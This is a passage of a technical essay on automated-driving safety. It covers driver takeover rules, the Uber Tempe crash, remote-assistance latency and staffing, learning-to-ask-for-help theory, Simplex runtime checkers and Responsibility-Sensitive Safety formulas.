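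Once the risk is imminent, the system must brake as hard as necessary and may also steer. It must continue the manoeuvre until the risk has gone or the driver deactivates the system, and it may delay that deactivation until the risk has gone. It may also reduce or suppress any driver input that would cause an imminent collision. According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but these provisions can allow the system's decisions to take priority over the driver's in an emergency.

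Under the 2021 text, the car could swerve only within its own lane. The 2023 text permits an "evasive lane crossing" if the sensors to the front, side and rear give enough information to assess the danger. The crossing must be at least as safe as avoiding the collision by braking, and it must not hit anyone in the car's predicted path or force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably. The system should also aim to avoid crossing the marking if the hazard was within its declared detection range before it became imminent, so the manufacturer cannot plan on swerving to make up for braking late.

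The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available to take over. The car must have confirmed this separately from at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 s. Otherwise, the system warns the driver and issues a transition demand within 15 s. In the slowest case allowed, a driver who falls asleep just after the last confirmation could be unavailable for 55 s before the car begins its stop: 30 s until the warning, 15 s of warning and 10 s of transition demand. The system has to be able to drive safely throughout that time.

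The driver can end the takeover demand by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting a gaze directed at the road or the mirrors. This is a stricter test than in the experiments that count the first movement of the wheel as a takeover, although a driver can look at the road without understanding the situation. The car must also suspend other activities on its own displays when it issues the demand. It cannot do the same for a handheld phone, and in direct comparisons within experiments, holding a device delayed takeovers by an average of 1.33 s.

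### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushing a bicycle walked across N. Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 was approaching at 44 mph (71 km/h) under the control of an ADS that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing. An operator sat in the driving seat to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The car struck the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her.

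According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact but never classified her as one. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

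| Time before impact | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle, predicted to stay still | Still looking down |
| 1.5 s | Plans to pass to the right of an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
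| 0.2 s | Ends the suppression, sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Loses control to the operator | Turns the wheel |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression" and was concerned that, without it, false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take control, but the system gave her no indication that the suppression had begun. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after the delay, the system used it. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the severity of an impact.

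The system also limited how quickly braking could increase. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 s to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 s remained when the system detected the danger. If the car had started braking immediately within that limit, it would still have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph, so removing the suppression alone would have helped little. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations that Volvo later simulated with idealised sensors.

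The system's design left emergency braking beyond these limits to the operator. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The alert came 0.2 s before impact, too late for anyone to act. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to respond. The shorter figure is counted from when the car left a curve, 3.9 s before impact. If the operator had applied full braking within 1.9 s of that point, the car would have stopped in time.

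In the meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues' model gives a mean takeover time of 1.8 s for a Level 2 driver with no other task and no alert in an urgent situation. An average attentive driver who noticed the woman only after the curve would have had a tenth of a second to spare, and a somewhat slower one would have hit her at reduced speed. Uber told its operators to keep their hands and a foot hovering over the controls, which should have made them faster. The NTSB reasonably concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity, but avoiding it was far from certain.

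The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

### Whether to keep a supervising driver

A supervising driver can notice errors that the system does not detect. On the night of the Tempe crash, the ADS reported no sensor or system failure. Its data did not call for a transition demand, because for several seconds they placed the object ahead outside the car's path. A person watching the road would have had a good chance of recognising a woman with a bicycle. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar clothing from 194 m away. That distance is generous, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, but the car would have taken almost 10 s to cover it at its actual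 speed.

People can also take over in time when the system warns them of a problem. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control 3 s later. A response of about 3 s is quick enough if one sensor fails while the others still work, or if the lane lines gradually fade.

However, this argument depends on the driver continuing to watch. The NTSB describes "automation complacency", a decline in how well people monitor an automated system. Research has found it in air traffic control and simulated industrial plants as well as in vehicles. People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so improving the system makes its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She had three weeks of training and watching the road was her job,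 so she had more reason to stay alert than an ordinary car owner. She was using a phone, and other operators had done the same. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year, although it said it seldom checked the videos.

Monitoring can reduce the problem. After the crash, Uber put a second operator in each car and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. Neither measure gives the driver more time in a fast emergency. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a Level 2 driver responds about half a second sooner than one at Level 3 or above, other things being equal, but still takes 1.62 s. When the pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a car at 30 km/h, the driver has 0.8 s to respond.

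A fast intervention can also go wrong. In an earlier incident, an Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane and steered into a parked car. That may have been better than a head-on collision, but a person who has been watching passively has to make such a choice almost immediately after taking the wheel.

The case for a supervising driver is therefore strongest for errors that develop over several seconds, especially those that the system cannot report. It does not justify making the system wait for the driver before braking. After the crash, Uber changed the ADS so that it no longer suppressed braking and braked hard even when this could only reduce the severity of an impact. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how often the car would brake unnecessarily at the speed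 it was driving in Tempe.

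## Asking a person at a remote centre

A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat, so any human advice has to come from a remote centre. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries in the United States, compares a remote assistant to the dispatcher who advises a human lorry driver. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's agents answer specific requests but do not monitor cars, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. An agent usually sees the street for the first time when the request arrives, whereas a driver in the seat already knows the road and the speed.

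### How long an answer takes

The time between the appearance of a problem and the arrival of an answer is a sum of six parts:

response time = recognising the need + sending the data + waiting for a free agent + understanding the scene + deciding + returning the answer

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a large object in its lane 100 m ahead and cannot determine whether it is a plastic sheet or something solid. Waymo's letter to a US senator gives a median network latency of about 150 ms in each direction for its American centres. The letter describes the average time from request to advice, including the agent's work, as "a matter of seconds". No company has published a breakdown of that time, so every value in the table except the network delay is an assumption.

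| Part | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle recognises that it needs help | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| The request and images reach the centre | 0.15 s | 2 m |
| The request waits for a free agent | 2 s | 28 m |
| The agent works out what is happening | 4 s | 56 m |
| The agent decides and enters an answer | 1 s | 14 m |
| The answer reaches the vehicle | 0.15 s | 2 m |
| Total | 7.8 s | 108 m |

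At constant speed, the car would hit the object before the answer came. The network accounts for 0.3 s of the 7.8 s, or 4 per cent. If an agent is free at once and needs only 2 s to understand the scene, the total falls to 3.8 s and the network's share rises to only 8 per cent. A much slower link, with a delay of 500 ms each way, would add 0.7 s to the original total. A queue of a few more requests could easily add more.

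Understanding the scene may take longer than four seconds. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers sitting in the car took 2.7 s on average just to make their first movement.

When a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h, the delays in the vehicle's own camera and actuators leave a little under half a second for a decision. Sending a message to the centre and back takes 0.3 s of that at Waymo's median latency. The remaining time, less than 0.2 s, is too short for a person to see the pedestrian, understand the situation and answer, however many staff the centre has.

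### What seven companies disclosed

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies about their remote operators. He asked for the average and worst-case time from a vehicle's request until a person starts dealing with it, and from that person's intervention until the vehicle carries out the instruction (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The first interval includes any time the request spends in a queue. The companies that gave figures mostly gave network latency instead, which is the smallest part of the total delay and the easiest to measure.

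The table shows the one-way latencies from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), which combines the companies' letters with later answers to the senator's staff.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, centres in the United States | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, centres in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not given |
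| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the centre, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The report summarises average delays as ranging from 100 ms to at least 300 ms. Motional's figures show that the delay depends on direction, because the vehicle has to send video, which is far more data than the short instruction it receives. The companies' figures are hard to compare because Waymo gave medians, May Mobility gave a general range, and a worst case means little without the period over which the company measured it.

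All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles ask for help. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can calculate how long a request is likely to wait. Waymo did disclose that in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how the requests are spread over time. If each vehicle sends a request every half-hour and an agent spends 20 s on it, the resulting 6,000 requests an hour would keep 33 agents busy on average, and hardly any request would have to wait. If the rate tripled, 300 requests would arrive every minute, but the 70 agents could answer only 210, so the backlog would grow by 90 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request would wait more than four minutes, even though the network was as fast as before.

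The real numbers could be better or worse. Waymo states in its letter that the driving software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, which reduces the agents' workload. But agents are allowed to answer only the types of request they are certified for, and the 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions, the police and towing, so fewer than 70 agents can answer any one type of request.

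### Driving the vehicle from a distance

Network delay matters much more in remote driving, where the operator controls the vehicle directly. Of the seven companies, only Tesla reported that its operators may do this. Tesla's letter describes it as a last resort for moving a vehicle out of an awkward position without waiting for somebody to reach it. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits the speed to 10 mph (16 km/h). The system also checks connection quality before accepting commands. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph and a fixed steering angle. The company had never used it outside training.

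The senator's office compared the companies' latencies with a threshold of 300 ms, which it attributes to a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues on remote driving. In its February letter, the office wrote that a latency of 300 ms can "reduce driving performance", but in its March report it wrote that this latency can make remote driving dangerous. The second claim is much stronger, since a person who steers less precisely at walking pace may not endanger anyone. Neither claim applies to remote assistance, and the office acknowledges in the report that no research has identified a latency at which assistance becomes dangerous.

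A one-way figure also understates the delay a remote driver would face, because the driver sees the road late and the vehicle then receives the command late. On Waymo's links to the Philippines, these two delays would total 500 ms. The camera and actuators would add nearly 400 ms if they were as slow as those on the remotely driven test vehicle, and a faster network would not shorten that part.

With a total delay of 500 ms, a car travels 7 m at 50 km/h before it responds to what the remote driver has seen. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it travels 2.2 m. The speed limit therefore improves safety more than a faster connection would. It also means that operators can't use remote driving to avoid collisions in normal traffic, because 50 km/h is far above the speed at which they may take over. Tesla gives no latency figure, which still matters because it is the only one of the seven companies whose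 operators steer by what they see on a screen.

### Whether slow links endanger vehicles

Senator Edward J. Markey argues that an operator with a slow connection may see outdated images and give advice that is wrong by the time it reaches the vehicle. He warns in his report that dangerous situations can arise within tenths of a second. In March 2026 he urged the federal safety regulator to investigate, and his office announced a bill that would set standards for latency and for where operators work.

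The companies reply that their vehicles drive safely without advice. Waymo told the senator that its onboard system handles collision avoidance and that it does not design its requests to help with this. Zoox says a robotaxi would not follow advice based on old images if the advice conflicted with what the vehicle detected. Aurora requires its lorries to remain just as safe if no answer arrives, for example by pulling off the motorway by themselves. Motional designs its vehicles to stop on their own if they lose the connection.

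The companies have the better argument on collision avoidance. A remote agent cannot help in time when a child steps into the road, whether the link takes 100 ms or 300 ms, and a vehicle that needed help at that moment would be unsafe on any network. A legal limit on latency also would not shorten the wait for an agent or the time the agent needs to think.

Markey's objection to the fallback is harder to answer. In their reply, the companies assume that a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, without guidance. But a vehicle may have requested help because its software could not interpret the road, and the same failure could lead it to stop in an unsafe place. Markey also doubts that vehicles reliably reject bad advice, and his report cites a case in which one did not.

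### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for these signals on a road like this one. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction stopped. Three other vehicles drove past the bus.

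The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Nobody was hurt. This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The agency has not yet determined the probable cause.

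A slow link seems unlikely to have shown the agent outdated images, a possibility Markey raises in his report. The agent worked at one of Waymo's American centres, the car was standing still, and another vehicle had time to pass between the question and the answer. A delay of a few hundred milliseconds would have changed little in what the agent saw. The NTSB's account does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer.

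The car had correctly stopped by itself, and human approval then released it from a safe position. Its ability to reject bad advice gave little protection here because the agent had answered the question that the software could not settle. If an agent suggests a path through a parked van, the car can check the suggestion against its own sensor data. But if the software cannot determine whether a bus is showing its signals and a person tells it that they are off, the car may have no reliable data to check that answer against.

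A safer design could give the two answers different weight. If the agent wrongly answers "yes", the car waits a little longer behind a bus, but a wrong "no" can send it towards children crossing the road. The operator could therefore require a second agent to confirm a "no", or keep the car stationary while its own software detects an extended stop arm. Both measures would add a delay, which is usually acceptable when the car has already stopped for a bus.

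Waymo knew about the problem before this incident. NHTSA had opened an evaluation of its cars passing school buses in October 2025, and in December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The Austin school district reported another case two days after the one on East Oltorf Street. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one more on 25 March and does not mention a remote agent. The wrong answer in January therefore explains at most part of the wider problem with school buses.

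### The power cut in San Francisco

The agent in Austin answered in time but wrongly, whereas in San Francisco, on 20 December 2025, many answers came too late. A power cut affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden rise in requests created a backlog.

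Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests to remote agents rose well above normal, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections because their software was designed to keep them there until an agent replied. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

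Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company classed as needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases. Waymo says the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for an answer.

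A pool of agents works well when vehicles need help at unrelated times, because a busy minute in one city is likely to coincide with a quiet one elsewhere. In a power cut, hundreds of vehicles need help with the same problem at the same time. If all 829 had sent a request at once, 70 agents spending 20 s on each would have needed about four minutes to reach the last car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, so a disaster can increase the number of requests while weakening the links that carry them.

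The delays also affected people outside the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third delayed a bus or tram by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was separate from the queue for the vehicles' own requests, which was also overloaded.

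The city warns that it cannot use its records to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. The individual delays still clearly show that a stationary vehicle can do harm. By stopping, each car avoided the immediate danger of crossing a junction without signals, but a stop that is harmless for ten seconds can obstruct an ambulance if it lasts ten minutes.

The order in which agents answer vehicles can also matter. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean releasing particular cars first. If the queue treats every vehicle separately, an agent may release a car while the one blocking it is still waiting.

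Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service and is now adapting them to its larger fleet. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. These changes address the cause of the backlog better than a faster network would have, because they leave more decisions to the software.

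### What the theory of asking for help assumes

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when an agent that learns while it acts, and can make irreversible mistakes, should ask for help instead of acting alone. Most learning algorithms find out how good an action is by trying it, which is unacceptable if one trial can kill someone. The agent in this paper can consult a mentor instead.

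At each time step t, the agent observes an input x_t and either chooses an action y_t or queries the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. With a payoff of 0.9999 at every step, an agent has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, so a regret near zero means the agent is almost as safe as the mentor.

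Plaut and colleagues assume that experience carries over between similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's action for input x′ when the input is x, the payoff falls by at most L‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. Their first result is that, even under this assumption, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain, in the worst case, to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided.

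The positive result also assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. One version also requires the inputs to be spread out rather than chosen exactly by an adversary. Under these assumptions, the regret and the share of steps with a query both approach zero as the number of steps grows, so the agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor and hardly needs to ask any more.

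In this model an answer takes no time. When the agent queries at step t, it receives the mentor's action for x_t and that action's payoff within the same step, so the answer always arrives before the agent has to act and before the situation changes. The paper's introduction gives the example of a robotic vehicle with a human driver who can take over in emergencies. But that driver needs a second or two to respond even when supervising, and a person at a remote centre needs several seconds.

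The same notation can show what a delay changes. Suppose that the answer takes d steps and that the vehicle performs some waiting action w until then. The probability of avoiding catastrophe from the question to the answer is then

μ_t(x_t, w) × … × μ_{t+d−1}(x_{t+d−1}, w) × μ_{t+d}(x_{t+d}, π(x_t))

where π(x_t) is the mentor's answer to the original situation. The last factor contains the problem that worries Markey, since the vehicle applies an old answer to a new scene. Under the assumption about similar situations, this costs at most L‖x_{t+d} − x_t‖ compared with a fresh answer, which is little if the scene has hardly changed.

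The other factors describe the wait itself, and the paper's assumptions do not guarantee that they are close to 1. If the vehicle waits by continuing towards a pedestrian, their product is close to zero and even a perfect mentor is useless. If every wait carried the same small probability of catastrophe, an agent that kept asking could never reduce its regret to zero, even with a perfect mentor. The guarantee can hold despite a delay only if the vehicle has a waiting action that is almost entirely safe.

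The simplest form of learning to defer, a related approach, has a similar limitation. Developers train a model together with a rule that passes a case to an expert when the model's expected error is greater than the expert's expected error plus a fixed penalty for the consultation. A fixed penalty suits medical scans, because a scan looks the same when a radiologist opens it an hour later. For a moving vehicle, the penalty must also include the harm expected during the wait, which depends on the speed, the road and the length of the queue. With a pedestrian 12 m ahead, that harm outweighs any advantage in the expert's judgement, so the rule would never pass the decision to the expert.

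### The safe-waiting rule

A remote query is therefore usable only if the vehicle can reach a safe state without help and hold it until the answer comes. It must be able to wait for a slow response in bad conditions, because a vehicle that can wait only as long as the average response takes will often run out of time.

The vehicle does not always have to stop before it gets an answer. The car that detects the unknown object 100 m ahead can keep its speed for 4.5 s, then brake gently at 3 m/s² and stop 5 m short of the object. In the worked case, the answer arrives after 7.8 s, when the car has slowed to about 15 km/h. If the object is a plastic sheet, the car can speed up again. If no answer comes, it stops. The advice saves time, but the car can avoid hitting the object without it, provided that the traffic behind can slow down too.

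On a motorway, stopping in a live lane may be more dangerous than the problem that prompted the request. A lorry should therefore leave the lane before it relies on an answer, as Aurora designs its lorries to do. If it needs advice to find a way off the road, the query fails the rule, however quickly the centre normally responds.

The rule protects against a delayed answer but not a wrong one. The car in Austin satisfied it, since it could have waited in front of the bus until the children had boarded. Permission to leave a safe state therefore needs a separate check, especially when the vehicle cannot verify the answer.

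A safe state can also be temporary. At a junction where the signals are dark, a car may be able to wait for several seconds without obstructing anyone, but the stop becomes a hazard as the queue behind it grows or an ambulance approaches. The vehicle therefore needs a time limit for each query and an action to take on its own when the limit passes. Engineers must test that action as a decision the vehicle takes alone, because on a day like 20 December it will have to act without help. At a dark signal, the vehicle could treat the junction as a four-way stop, as Waymo's cars were designed to do, or pull over before reaching it if the software is not confident enough to cross.

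## Bounding a learned driver with checks and a fallback

When nobody can respond in time, the vehicle has to catch its own errors. The main engineering approach is to have a learned planner propose each action, check it with a simpler checker, and switch to a fallback if it fails the check. Engineers call this design Simplex, or doer/checker, and the checker is a type of runtime monitor. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex began as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, with a trusted controller ready to take over.

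Engineers have to justify only the checker and the fallback, which can both be simple, so nobody has to understand the network. However, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out that a fallback built to guarantee safety may perform worse in other respects. In a car, the fallback may only be able to brake.

### One control cycle

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, write one control cycle as a short algorithm:

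1. The learned planner proposes an action.
2. The checker tests it against safety constraints, such as being able to stop before any detected obstacle. If the action passes, the vehicle carries it out.
3. If it fails, the checker sends the violated constraints to the planner, which calculates a new action.
4. If the new action passes, the vehicle carries it out. Otherwise the fallback acts.

An earlier version of the design omits step 3 and goes straight to the fallback.

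Bansal and colleagues prove that every action this algorithm selects is safe, under two main assumptions. The checker must never pass an unsafe action, and the vehicle must start in a state from which the fallback works, with the fallback keeping it in such states. The checker therefore has to reject a proposed action while the fallback still has time to act.

In the earlier example, a pedestrian is 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 5.0 m to stop, plus the 2.2 m it covers during the 0.27 s that the brakes take to respond, so the fallback needs 7.2 m. Suppose that a cycle lasts 0.1 s and that the planner has missed the pedestrian and keeps proposing a constant speed. The checker, which has detected her, can accept this proposal five times, because each time the car will still have room to stop one cycle later. By the sixth proposal she is 7.8 m away.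 Another cycle at constant speed would leave only 7.0 m, so the checker rejects the proposal and the car stops about 0.6 m in front of her.

Any second attempt by the planner has to fit within the same margin. At this speed, the car covers 0.3 m in the 35 ms DRIFT needs to produce a plan, but 7.9 m in the 944 ms the accelerated Alpamayo takes on a Jetson Thor. With the slower model, the fallback would have to start braking without waiting for a new plan. A second attempt helps when there is time. In one of Bansal and colleagues' simulations, a planner that could use the checker's constraints completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle it had originally missed.

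The checker also enforces only the constraints its designers give it. Existing designs mostly check for collisions, departures from the drivable area and manoeuvres the vehicle cannot perform, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The Waymo car that passed the school bus in Austin hit nobody, so a check for collisions alone might have accepted its trajectory. Checking the trajectory against traffic law would have required determining whether the bus was showing its signals, which the software could not do.

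### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker needs a precise definition of a safe action. One of the best-known definitions for road vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance and automated driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS, which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. A car that follows these formulas should never cause a collision, though it can still be in one, for example if traffic surrounds it and another driver steers into it.

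The central formula gives the minimum safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + a_accel·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_accel·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)}

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s or 3 s |
| a_accel | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 2 m/s² |
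| b_min | Least braking that the rear car must then apply | 5 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes an unfavourable case in which the front car brakes hard, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only moderately. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance from the higher speed, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

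| | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at 20 m/s during the response time | 10.0 m | 60.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.25 m | 9.0 m |
| Braking distance of the rear car | 44.1 m | 67.6 m |
| Minus braking distance of the front car | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Minimum safe gap | 29.35 m | 111.6 m |

A response time of 0.5 s is realistic for fast onboard software, while 3 s is closer to the time a distracted person needs to take over. A car that depended on such a person would have to stay 5.6 s behind the car in front, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Much of the difference between the two following distances comes from assuming that the rear car accelerates during the response time. If it held its speed instead, the gaps would be 25 m for a 0.5 s response and 75 m for a 3 s response.

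When the gap falls below d_min, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". For up to ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a_accel. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe or it has stopped. If it stops, it must stay stopped while the situation is dangerous. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways movement, which allows for both cars drifting towards each other during the response time before they correct their course. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthways and sideways. The required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last, so a car that has closed in from behind must brake, and a car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting. If the other driver doesn't respond properly, the car must also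 make an evasive manoeuvre, provided that one can avoid the collision without violating the rules towards anyone else.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts with a safe gap and always responds properly will not hit the car in front, as long as that car neither reverses nor brakes harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the result for movement along the lane. The paper also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Nobody can do this for a large learned planner, which is a strong reason to put the rule in a separate component.

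The proof does not determine which values to use. If the front car brakes at 9.81 m/s², the value that Ackermann and colleagues use for dry asphalt, the rear car with the 0.5 s response needs a gap of 34 m, so 29.35 m is no longer enough. Setting b_max to infinity would remove the problem, but the rear car would then have to treat every car in front as stationary and keep a gap of 54 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters because the values determine how much risk a car may take to keep traffic moving.

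### When the planner and checker share an error

An RSS check is reliable only if the positions and speeds it receives are accurate. Suppose the real gap in the 0.5 s example is 27 m, but the perception software overestimates distances by 10 per cent. The checker receives 29.7 m and approves the gap, although the real gap is more than 2 m too short. The error in Tempe was much larger. For several seconds, Uber's perception software placed the woman outside the car's path, so a checker using the same data could have approved the plan to keep driving.

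Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of a second component. If the planner misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the checker independently misses one in 1,000, both miss one in ten million. But if a tenth of the planner's misses have a cause that also makes the checker miss the obstacle, both miss about one in 100,000, a hundred times as many. Testing the two components separately would not reveal this higher rate.

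In a related result, Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee no longer holds if the checker takes data from a stage on which the planner's obstacle detection also depends, because a fault in that stage can affect both. Their checker uses a separate detector that finds obstacles in lidar data by their geometry. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least k·x + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. A low obstacle has to be closer before detection is certain, which limits how fast the car can travel and still be sure of stopping in time. The detector does not have to classify what it finds, so the changes of classification that delayed Uber's system would not affect it.

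However, the guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues argue that it also applies to vehicles moving away from the car, but acknowledge that crossing traffic is an unsolved problem. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover people crossing the road, such as the woman in Tempe and the child in Santa Monica. A geometric check of this kind is better suited to obstacles like a stationary lorry on a motorway.

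Two channels can share more than software. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists sensors, power, processors, memory, communication and timing among the common causes of failure that a safety case has to examine. It also notes that splitting a system in two doesn't by itself prove that the parts are independent, or establish an integrity level (a grade of how rigorously engineers must develop a part). Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such safety cases for a British defence laboratory, recommend looking for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold. A camera that feeds both the planner and the checker is one such reason, even if both have passed every test so far.

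The case for a separate checker is still strong, even if the separation is imperfect. Uber had disabled the Tempe car's automatic emergency braking, a separate system that avoided the collision in most of Volvo's simulations.

### When the fallback is dangerous

A fallback that always brakes hard can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car and a lorry are travelling at 20 m/s, with the lorry 25 m behind. The lorry driver takes 1.5 s to respond and brakes at 5 m/s², so the lorry needs 70 m to stop. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m. The lorry then has only 50 m in which to stop, so it hits the car at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). If the car brakes at 4 m/s², the lorry stops 5 m behind it.

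Under RSS the lorry driver would be responsible, because the lorry is following too closely. But the people in the car could still be hurt, so a fallback should account for a lorry that the car's sensors can detect. If the checker has rejected a trajectory because a sensor failed on an empty stretch of road, gentle braking is clearly better. If a pedestrian is 12 m ahead, the car may have to brake hard and accept the risk of being hit from behind. UN Regulation No. 157 similarly distinguishes stopping for an unresponsive driver from avoiding an imminent collision.

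Besides working brakes, a safe fallback therefore needs a view to the rear and some information on why the checker intervened. Both add software that engineers have to justify. A fallback that can also steer needs still more, including a reliable estimate of the space in the next lane. At some point the fallback becomes almost as complex as the planner it is supposed to protect against, which is a good reason to keep it simple and to slow the car before the car needs a complex one.

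### Strict and loose checkers

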